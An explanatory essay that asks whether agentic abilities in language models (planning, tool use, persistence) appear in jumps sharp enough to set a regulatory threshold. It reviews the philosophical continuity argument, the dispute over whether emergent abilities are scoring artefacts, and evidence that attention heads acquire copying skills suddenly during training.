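# Does agentic capability in AI models appear abruptly enough to set a natural threshold?

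## What a natural threshold for agency would be

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Additional software lets the model search a database, edit files or place an order. Agentic capability is the ability to plan, use tools and keep pursuing a goal over many steps.

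Lawmakers who want stricter rules for highly agentic systems have to decide where those rules begin. A long line of thought in philosophy suggests that any starting point would be arbitrary, because agency diminishes gradually from people down to very simple organisms. Trained AI models could be an exception if they gain agentic capability in a jump, meaning a change far larger than expected from the earlier trend, over a small change in scale, training time or release date. Such a jump might serve as a natural threshold, a boundary set by how the systems differ rather than by anyone's choice.

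### The continuity argument

The continuity argument holds that because agency increases gradually from simple to complex systems, any line across it is arbitrary. One of its main parts comes from the philosophy of mind. In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The method works on people nearly all the time. It also works, in less detail, on birds, clams, a chess computer and even a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity this way is a believer in the full sense. He excludes a lectern because describing it as wanting to stay where it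 is yields no prediction that people could not already make.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, then an ear, then enough geography to infer cold from the fact that it is in Winnipeg in December, then the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, the device fits its surroundings more closely, and it becomes harder to think of any other job the same mechanism could do. Dennett writes that "there is no magic moment" at which real representation of the world begins. He thinks that anyone who tried to separate systems that truly have beliefs from those that only act as if they do would either never finish or have to draw the line arbitrarily. But he adds that the differences of degree are so great that understanding the inside of a thermostat helps very little in understanding the inside of a person.

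Philosophers of biology reach a similar view starting from living things. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2025) proposes what he calls the life–mind continuity thesis, which holds that the concepts of individuality, agency, sense-making and value needed to explain life are also the ones needed to explain mind. *Natural Agency* (Fulda, 2017) places single-celled organisms on a continuum of agency that runs up to the most sophisticated cognitive agents. But continuity in Thompson's sense does not by itself imply that the steps from life to mind are small. In an earlier formulation, quoted in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (Wheeler, 2011), Thompson claims that life and mind share basic principles of organisation, and two things can share those principles and still differ greatly.

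In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin gives the fullest defence of the claim about small steps. He finds it implausible that parents without true cognition ever had offspring with it, or that an embryo without preferences abruptly becomes an animal that has them. He also argues that, since researchers can now combine living cells and robotics in any proportion, no specific number of cells marks the point at which a robot's cognition becomes real. Finally, he makes the empirical claim that transitions between levels of cognitive function "have not been shown to be binary or rapid" on the timescale of an individual agent.

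*Taming of the Abrupt Emergence*, a paper on consciousness, draws on Dennett and Levin together to reconstruct a continuity argument about mind. For agency, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Agency consists of capacities, such as pursuing goals and adjusting to circumstances, that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent.
2. Between any system that plainly has agency and any system that plainly lacks it there is a series of intermediate systems, each only slightly different from its neighbours. Evolution and development have produced many of them, and engineers could build others.
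3. No step in the series stands out from the rest.
4. Where no step stands out, whoever draws a line has to place it for reasons that do not come from the systems themselves.
5. So every line between agents and non-agents is arbitrary.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco objects to treating agency as a matter of degree. He considers it a psychological concept that belongs with intentions, deliberation and personhood, so a bacterium does not have a small amount of it. Other writers accept degrees but still draw lines. Fulda counts bacteria as adaptive agents but not as cognitive ones.

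Gradual accounts of machine agency can also include a boundary. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) defines "functional agency" by three conditions: the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. The paper treats functional agency as a spectrum and grades a thermostat, a self-driving car, a robotic gripper, a language model and a human on each condition, but it excludes the thermostat from functional agency because a thermostat cannot adapt. Showing that agency comes in degrees therefore doesn't show that it lacks a principled boundary, and the continuity argument depends on both claims.

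A jump in the agentic capability of AI models would contradict the premise that no step stands out. That premise is empirical, and the evidence for it comes mostly from evolution and development, where change is slow and each generation resembles the last. A company, by contrast, can train its next model with ten times the computation of the previous one, and the biological evidence doesn't show that ability must increase smoothly across such a step.

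The premise about intermediate systems makes the matter harder to settle, because engineers could later train a model of in-between size. If that model had in-between ability, the apparent jump would just reflect a gap in the sample of models. If it performed like the next smaller or next larger model, the jump would be much harder to explain away. Dennett could still say that the systems on either side differ only in degree, even if the difference is very large. A jump would thus count against the conclusion that every line is arbitrary, at least for this class of systems, but not against the idea that agency comes in degrees.

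### Planning, tool use and persistence

Agency in general is too vague to measure, so the evidence has to concern particular abilities. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives usable definitions and everyday examples of such abilities. The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the test environment. In late 2025, they had a range of models act as customer-support staff for a fictional online shop selling computer parts.

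Planning is the ability to break a task into parts, set intermediate goals and carry them out in a workable order. In one task, the shop has recalled a motherboard and an employee wants a list of customers who ordered it in August. The order search requires a product number, which the request does not include, so the model has to look up the number before searching the orders. Two of the weaker models went straight to the order search and entered the product's name in the product number field.

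Tool use is the ability to pick the right outside program, give it the right inputs and use what it returns. For example, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was asked to find gold and platinum customers with open high-priority support tickets. It found the customers correctly, but then entered "high" as the ticket's status, although the search form had a separate field for priority.

Persistent goal pursuit is the ability to keep working towards a goal over many steps, including after something goes wrong. Definitions tend to stress either recovery from setbacks or duration. Levin defines persistence as the capacity to reach a goal state despite perturbations. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of AI agents from computer science. One of them, by Shavit and colleagues, requires actions that consistently contribute to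 goals over an extended period.

The shop provides an example of recovery. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spells as one word, so the search found nothing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models told the customer that the shop did not carry those cards. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name. Ritchie and colleagues call this adaptability. A single retry is little evidence of whether a model would persist through a task that lasts a week.

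Persistence in this sense describes how a system behaves. It is easy to confuse with storage, but a system can store a task for months without working on it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that people use one name for conversation history, a resumable task record, a learned skill and a lasting permission, although these are different things.

Researchers can measure the three abilities separately, but a failure in one can hide another. Ritchie and colleagues found that their weaker models seldom got far enough in a task for subtler judgement to matter, because they had already failed at tool use or planning. A test that counts only finished tasks can therefore make a model appear to lack an ability that it never had the chance to use.

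### Training and harnesses

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). The training program then adjusts all the parameters to make the actual next word slightly more probable, and repeats this process an enormous number of times.

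Progress in training is usually measured by the loss. If the model assigned probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Nobody enters facts or skills by hand at any stage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

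The second stage that matters here is reinforcement learning, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as a cycle of observation, action and reward in which the learner adjusts to collect as much reward as possible over time. For a language model, the task might be to repair a faulty program. The model makes several attempts, each perhaps dozens of steps long, and an automatic checker runs the program after each one. The training algorithm then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Unlike text prediction, which rewards a model for resembling what people wrote, reinforcement learning can reward it for getting a result.

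The model still only produces text, so to act it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness gives the model a list of tools, reads its output, runs any tool the output calls for, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until some rule ends the loop. Many harnesses add long-term memory, automatic retries, spending limits and points at which a person must approve an action. Zhu and Cai write the system as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), for model, harness, environment and the user or institution that delegates the work, and they argue that any reported result should be attributed to *S*, not to *M* alone. Their main example is SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks whose designers gave the model simpler commands and clearer feedback for finding and editing code. Such changes to the harness can raise a score materially without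 any change to the model.

For this reason Zhu and Cai distrust the phrase "more agentic". People use it to mean a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or a more consequential environment, and none of these implies the others.

### Three axes on which a jump may appear

Any claim about a jump needs a horizontal axis, and the literature uses at least three.

Scale is a model's size, counted in parameters, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers study its effects by comparing finished models, ideally ones from the same family that differ in little else. According to CSET, loss on ordinary text falls smoothly and predictably as scale increases, while scores on individual tasks change less evenly, and the well-known claim that some abilities emerge in large models is about scale.

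To measure capability over training time, researchers save copies of a single model as it learns and test each one. They can save copies as often as they like, so they can examine a suspected jump in detail, which is rarely affordable when every point on the chart requires training another large model.

The release-date axis compares the best systems available across the whole industry at different times, such as this spring and last autumn. Lawmakers and the public experience progress on this axis, but it is the hardest of the three to interpret because successive releases may differ in scale, data, training method and harness all at once.

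The same ability can jump on one chart and rise gradually on another. If an ability grows smoothly with the logarithm of training computation, but a company skips the sizes in between and releases a model trained with a hundred times the computation of its last one, users will see a sudden jump between release dates even though there is none by scale. Averaging can have the opposite effect. If every training run picks up a skill suddenly, but each at a different point in training, a chart of the average will show a gentle slope.

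### Four things that people call abrupt

Even with the axis fixed, "abrupt" has several meanings, and they bear differently on the continuity argument.

A true discontinuity is a break in the curve where two models on either side differ widely in ability, however close together they are. No finite set of experiments can strictly establish such a break, but experiments can compare models that are closer and closer together and test whether the gap in ability closes.

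A rise can also be steep but continuous. Such a rise is often described by the S-shaped curve *p*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))), where *p* is the success rate, *x* is the base-ten logarithm of training computation, *x*₀ is the point at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets the steepness. To go from 10% success to 90%, *x* must increase by about 4.4/*k*, which means roughly 160 times more computation if *k* = 2 and about 1.7 times more if *k* = 20. If a laboratory's models are a factor of ten apart in computation, the steeper curve will look like a discontinuity. The difference may hardly matter to someone who only wants a practical threshold, provided few real systems fall within the steep part of the curve.

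Results are bimodal when they fall into two separate clusters with little between them. For example, if the same model were trained ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), three runs might score 90% and seven 5%. The average would be 30.5%, though no run scored close to that. As scale increases, the share of successful runs may rise fairly smoothly, so the average looks gradual even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. Expensive models are normally trained only once at each size, so the effect of a lucky seed can be mistaken for a jump caused by scale.

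Lastly, people call a rise abrupt when nobody predicted it, but whether a rise was predicted depends on the forecasters as much as on the models. CSET reports that in 2021 researchers in a forecasting competition run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, while the forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much closer. The first miss might reflect an abrupt change in the rate of progress or just poor guesses about a smooth trend. A sudden change can also be predictable, as when water freezes. A discontinuity, a very steep rise or a gap between two clusters would each give a reason to single out some step in the series, but the mere fact that a rise was unpredicted does not answer the continuity argument.

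### Five tests for a usable threshold

A jump in agentic capability could be real and still make a poor threshold. To give lawmakers a useful line that reflects a real change in the systems, it would have to pass these tests.

1. It survives a change of scoring. Someone who grades the same answers in another reasonable way, for instance with partial credit in place of all-or-nothing marks, should still find the jump. If it disappears, it was a scoring artefact, a jump in the score produced by the way of counting success while the underlying skill improved gradually.

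2. It falls in roughly the same place for planning, tool use and persistence. If models acquired tool use at one scale and persistence at a scale a hundred times larger, there would be at least two candidate lines, and somebody would have to choose between them. The jump was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

3. It survives a change of training method or harness. A rule that names an amount of computation will misfire if the next training recipe produces the same abilities with a tenth of it, or if a better harness draws them out of a model that already sits below the line.

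4. Developers or regulators can detect it in time, which means before the system is in wide use. CSET gives reasons for caution about testing in general. Evaluations can usually show that a capability is present and not that it is absent. Simple techniques discovered after training, such as asking a model to reason step by step, can raise its performance a good deal. And after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, almost a year passed before researchers had designed and run trials of whether language models help people plan biological attacks.

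5. It marks a difference that matters for harm. Systems just above the line should be able to do clearly more damage than systems just below it, or damage of another kind. Ability is only part of this. As Zhu and Cai observe, a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while someone hands a weak one broad credentials.

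## How scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump

### The claim of 2022

The debate over jumps in language models took its present form with a 2022 survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google, Stanford, DeepMind and the University of North Carolina. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the trend among smaller models would not have predicted it. On a chart, scores stay close to random guessing across a wide range of model sizes, then climb well above it past a certain scale.

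The survey drew on published results for several families of models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The smallest LaMDA had about 2 million parameters. The largest PaLM had 540 billion and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. A typical test prompt contained a few solved examples and then a new problem for the model to answer without further training.

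On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA models' scores rose only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with roughly 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored much higher. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers had wondered whether the model's design was to blame, but PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

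Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always appears at the same scale. In the arithmetic test, one model family needed about five times as much training computation as the other before its scores jumped. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

The charts also have large gaps in training computation between models. According to the survey's list of training budgets, the largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much computation as the next largest. The factor is about 43 for Gopher and about 66 for Chinchilla. The rise on MMLU for Gopher and Chinchilla falls inside those gaps, where there was no model to test, so a sudden jump and a gradual rise would have produced the same two points.

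Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring might play a part, because when only a perfect answer counts, small improvements can go unrecorded until whole answers are correct. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. In the LaMDA family, loss on the correct answers fell as models got larger, even among models that scored near chance. But when they rescored three tasks with written answers using measures that give partial credit, the sudden rise remained. Some jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer that could be partly right. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

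### Ten steps that must all be right

A year later, Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring explained much more than that. They proposed that many reported jumps were scoring artefacts, produced mainly by how researchers counted success and partly by tests with too few questions.

The main idea needs only a little probability. Suppose a task has *L* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, its step accuracy. Suppose also that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, and that only a perfect result counts. The chance of success is then *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. For a task of ten steps:

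| Step accuracy *p* | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Raising step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 gives the model two more correct steps out of ten, but success rises by less than three percentage points. The same increase from 0.7 to 0.9 raises success by 32 points. The slope of *p*^*L* is *L* × *p*^(*L*−1), so a small gain in step accuracy adds about 200 times as much success at 0.9 as at 0.5. Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would think the model learned almost nothing for a long time and then learned the whole task.

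To connect this to scale, Schaeffer and colleagues treated each token of an answer as a step. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, following the power law (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one. By the definition of loss, the chance of getting one token right is *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*), and the chance of getting all *L* tokens right is roughly *p*^*L*. If the scorer counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls steadily as the model improves.

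Under this formula, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper on a logarithmic scale of model size. If *α* = −1/2, a model of size *c* gets a single token right about 37% of the time, and a model must be 100 times larger to get a ten-token answer right equally often. At this *α*, doubling the length of the answer moves the curve to models four times larger. An examiner could therefore move the apparent threshold to a larger model by setting longer sums, which would be strange if the threshold were natural.

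With these numbers, going from 10% to 90% success takes nearly 500 times as many parameters, so the increase would look like a jump only on a chart with few data points or on a small test.

As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption of independent steps is false for real models, whose errors tend to cluster. If a model either knows how to carry digits or does not, its digits will mostly be right or wrong together, and its success rate will be closer to *p* than to *p*^*L*. All-or-nothing scoring then hides much less of any gradual improvement, and a sudden rise in the score would have to come from a sudden rise in *p*. The derivation assumes that *p* improves smoothly, so it can only show that a jump might be an artefact. Experiments are needed to test that assumption.

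### The tests on arithmetic and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from their account. First, a score that changes in proportion to the number of errors should improve steadily. Second, a larger test should show that small models have low but real success. Third, as answers get longer, accuracy should fall roughly geometrically, while the number of wrong tokens should grow roughly in proportion to length.

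They tested these predictions on the four GPT-3 models publicly available at the time, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required exact answers, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Performance now improved steadily instead of jumping, and answer length affected it about as predicted.

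The two charts differ only because of the scoring, since the outputs were the same in both. But four models are weak evidence that a curve is smooth, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A gap that large weakens a claim of smooth improvement as much as a claim of a jump. Partial credit may also reflect something other than the ability to add. A model that doesn't know how to add can still get closer to the right answer by writing a number of the correct length, or by estimating the first digit from the rough size of the inputs.

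Schaeffer and colleagues could not query the other model families, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. They first searched for jumps with a formula that compares a model family's overall change in score with the typical change between neighbouring sizes, so that one large move stands out. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods. Two methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. One, exact string match, requires a perfect answer, and the other, multiple-choice grade, gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

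The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often those two methods were a task's main score. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct check on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took the tasks where its multiple-choice grade had shown a jump, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the outputs with the Brier score, which for a two-way question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer.

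They also raised a problem of selection. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families, some combinations will look like jumps by luck. (The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but multiplying its own figures gives about 88,000, which is still plenty.)

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. In another experiment, transformers (the kind of network used in language models) improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters. When success required classifying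 several characters in a row correctly, the improvement became a jump. Networks for reading handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

The vision experiments prove that scoring can produce a jump even when the model improves gradually, but they cannot show that scoring produced the jumps seen in language models. Schaeffer said in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's claim is weaker. It says that some previously reported abilities appear to be mirages, and that none of its results rule out real ones.

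### Too few test items

The lowest nonzero score on a test with *n* questions is 1/*n*. If a model's true success rate is *s*, the chance that it fails every question is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The model in the table with a step accuracy of 0.5 finishes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such tasks, it has a 90% chance of scoring zero. An evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

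A model that scores zero on a short test may still have some ability, and some of the original tests were very short. One of the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions, so each was worth about three percentage points. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even with exact answers required. On a logarithmic scale, the accuracy of the small models rose steadily towards that of the large one.

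This source of error is easier to fix than the choice of score, because evaluators only need to run more attempts. But each attempt at a long agentic task may take hours of computing and a purpose-built environment, so small tests will probably remain common.

### A surge on Korean multi-step questions

The dispute came up again with newer models. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, built a benchmark of 100 questions that combine Korean cultural knowledge with several steps of reasoning. In one question, someone says on Korea's National Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after that birthday. It has to recall that the holiday falls on 3 October, go back two days, go forward three and convert the result to the lunar calendar. In another set, the model must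 work out a person's zodiac sign, which takes up to seven steps involving Korean age conventions and forms of address.

Of the 20 models Son and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1 did best, averaging 45%. GPT-4o scored 30%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21%, and EXAONE 3.5, a 32-billion-parameter Korean model, 1%. Scores stayed near zero until training computation reached a level the researchers put at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply.

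That figure looks too high. Son and colleagues estimate computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and they place the surge between EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese model with 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-14B to reach 2 × 10²⁵ by that formula, its developers would have had to train it on about 240 trillion tokens, an implausible amount. The surge may well be real, but its position on the computation axis is doubtful. The chart also mixes models from many companies, and these models differ both in scale and in how much Korean text they learned from.

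Son and colleagues had GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test, compare each answer with a worked solution and name the first faulty step. They then fitted a straight line to the smaller models' accuracy at each step and used it to predict the accuracy of the five strongest models. The predictions held at every step except the last. On the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, which seems unlikely to be something only large models can do. They therefore suggested that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps and that the surge did not reflect a new ability.

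The formula for success over many steps can produce scores like those Son and colleagues report. If a zodiac question had seven equally hard and independent steps, the scores of 2% for EXAONE, 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for o1 would correspond to step accuracies of about 0.57, 0.70 and 0.92. That improvement is large, but much less abrupt than the final scores suggest. Son and colleagues hypothesize that errors accumulate across steps, and they expect that splitting the tasks into finer steps would reveal only straight lines. Their results don't clearly fit this hypothesis, because accumulating errors should start to bend the curve before the final step.

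### Plotting ability against training loss

The most substantial reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They plotted ability against training loss instead of computation. They reasoned that loss is a better guide to how much a model has learned, because two models trained with equal computation can end up with different losses if one is larger and the other saw more text.

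Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and ran 12 tests on copies saved about every 43 billion tokens.

On each test, models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained long enough to match a larger model's loss scored just as well. On eight of the tests, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose smoothly from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

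All 12 tests used all-or-nothing scoring, either exact match or multiple choice, yet only four showed a delayed start. Reading comprehension and MMLU even used much the same format, multiple-choice questions with worked examples. So all-or-nothing scoring does not always produce a jump, and something about the tasks must matter too. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the delay, since those four tests require specialised knowledge or several steps of calculation.

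Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score. A tipping point still appeared near the same loss. The Brier score did improve before that point, as Schaeffer and colleagues would have expected, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement had nothing to do with answering the questions. On a four-option exam where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% gets half that, 0.75, though it has learned no more about the questions. By this reasoning, only a drop below 0.75 counts as progress in answering the questions, and on MMLU and C-Eval that drop began at the tipping point.

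Du and colleagues made the same objection about the LaMDA tasks whose jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. They say that marking chance level on those charts shows that only the largest model does better than chance. They had to guess how the earlier paper had normalised its scores, so this part of their reply is less reliable than their own experiments.

Data from 2022 give this argument some support. Wei and colleagues looked at the probabilities that LaMDA models gave to right and wrong options on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options increased together, and they separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. A measure that follows only the right option would show smooth progress even at scales where the models could not tell the right options from the wrong ones.

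Du and colleagues describe performance by a function that is zero while the loss is above a threshold *η* and grows as the loss falls below it. In their experiments that growth was gradual, so the curve's slope changes at *η* but performance does not jump. Two models just either side of *η* would perform almost identically. The later climb cannot be predicted from the early trend, but a regulator who drew the line at *η* would be separating models that can barely do the task from models that cannot do it at all.

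A loss of 2.2 also does not transfer to other developers' models because, as Du and colleagues point out, the value depends on the training text and on how the software divides that text into tokens. They convert the loss threshold into a minimum number of parameters by assuming the usual power law between size and loss, but that minimum holds only for a fixed amount of training data, and more data would lower it. The agreement among the four tests is striking, but less so given that one is a translation of another and C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart to MMLU. Du and colleagues also rescored only the two exams with continuous measures. They kept all-or-nothing scoring for the mathematics problems, which resemble agentic work more closely because they need several steps.

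### Where the dispute stands

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth curve can underlie a sudden one, and that it probably did for GPT-3's arithmetic. Du and colleagues showed that some smooth curves come from measuring the wrong thing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the debate, similarly argues that this reply shifts the question from whether a score is continuous to how it compares with a suitable baseline for the task. The two sides still disagree about which measure reflects the ability. The number of wrong digits is a reasonable candidate for four-digit addition. But it is hard to see how a model could be getting better at the questions on a multiple-choice exam while it still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

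Later work has made it hard to argue that every reported jump is a mirage created by scoring. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes breaks that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models that differ only in their random seeds can form two clusters on a continuous score for addition.

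Much of this newer evidence comes from following individual models, often small ones, through training, while the 2022 claim was based on comparing finished models of different sizes. A jump during training may not appear when models of different sizes are compared, and vice versa. The survey also leaves open which changes in behaviour correspond to real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

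Another objection accepts the mathematics of the mirage argument but questions its relevance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing score itself. A program that fails its tests is of little use even if only a few characters are wrong, and many such tasks have no obvious partial score. The paper also warns that researchers may find a smooth measure only after a sudden jump has surprised them. Such a measure can still explain the jump, but it helps people prepare only if someone has chosen it beforehand and knows how to convert it into the chance of finishing the task.

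The main experiments in this dispute used sums, exam questions and short puzzles, which a model answers in one go, and none tested an agent. In the 2022 BIG-Bench results, tasks labelled as multi-step, as involving repeated interaction or as involving computer code were among the most likely to show no model beating chance at any size, so there was often no rise to explain in the skills closest to agency. Agents' scores are still especially prone to the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described, because a test of an agent usually counts only finished tasks and a task may have dozens of steps. Small gains in accuracy per step can then greatly increase the length of task that a model completes. Agents can also notice and correct mistakes, which the simple formula leaves out. A sudden rise in finished tasks could therefore come from slightly better steps, better recovery from mistakes or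 a new ability, and the final score alone would not show which.

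## Why some skills are learned suddenly during training

Researchers can test saved copies of a model from different points in training and track the probability the model gives to the correct next token, which avoids all-or-nothing scoring. For some simple skills, this probability stays near zero for a long time and then rises within a very short stretch of training. The best-supported explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one place in a text to another.

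### What an attention head does

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens and has many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights, which add up to one, to that token and those before it, then passes on information from them in proportion to the weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern. To complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", some head has to put most of its weight on the name that appears only once. Training begins with random parameters, so early patterns are close to uniform, and heads mix information from all these tokens about equally without singling out the right name.

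### Following one skill through training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when attention heads acquire useful patterns. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size using different random seeds.

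In the main task, the model sees a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, which it has to supply. The researchers dated the skill to the first saved copy of the model that gave the correct token the highest probability. They used this all-or-nothing criterion only to find when the skill appeared. When they plotted the correct token's probability, it stayed very small until that point, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

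For most of training, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart. A full run covers about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, so the rise between two consecutive copies took at most about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run. That is very steep, though the probability may have climbed continuously between them.

All ten models learned to copy at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though models of the same size learned at very different times.

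To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first saved version of the model that had the skill with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern in the later version. Then they replaced one head's pattern in the earlier version with its later pattern, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for each head, then transferred the 16 patterns with the largest effect together. The earlier version had failed the task, but with these patterns it recovered most of the later version's performance. Transferring fewer patterns gave a smaller gain. Two of the heads had nearly uniform attention weights in the earlier version. In the later version, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model needed to copy.

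So the rest of the network could already use the information once the heads supplied it. The earlier copy mainly hadn't learned where to attend. But the researchers chose the heads and tested them on the same prompt, so the result may overstate how well those 16 patterns would work on other prompts.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, asks for four kinds of evidence that a new mechanism causes a jump: an internal feature that predicts the ability, an intervention that removes the ability, another that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. The Pythia experiment provides much of this evidence, since it links the skill to particular heads and can make it appear one saved copy earlier. But it does not let us predict when a given language model will learn to copy.

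The same steep rise appeared in three other tasks: completing a word that had occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the last task, one attention head first put much of its weight on "John", then shifted most of it to "Mary".

Even within one model, different strings became predictable through copying at different times, so Baherwani and colleagues studied one prompt at a time. In the largest models, the heads that mattered for two strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, so the model was reusing some of the same heads. The researchers speculate that a model learns how to copy and when to copy separately. Because strings are learned at different times, a score averaged over many of them would rise less steeply than the score for any one.

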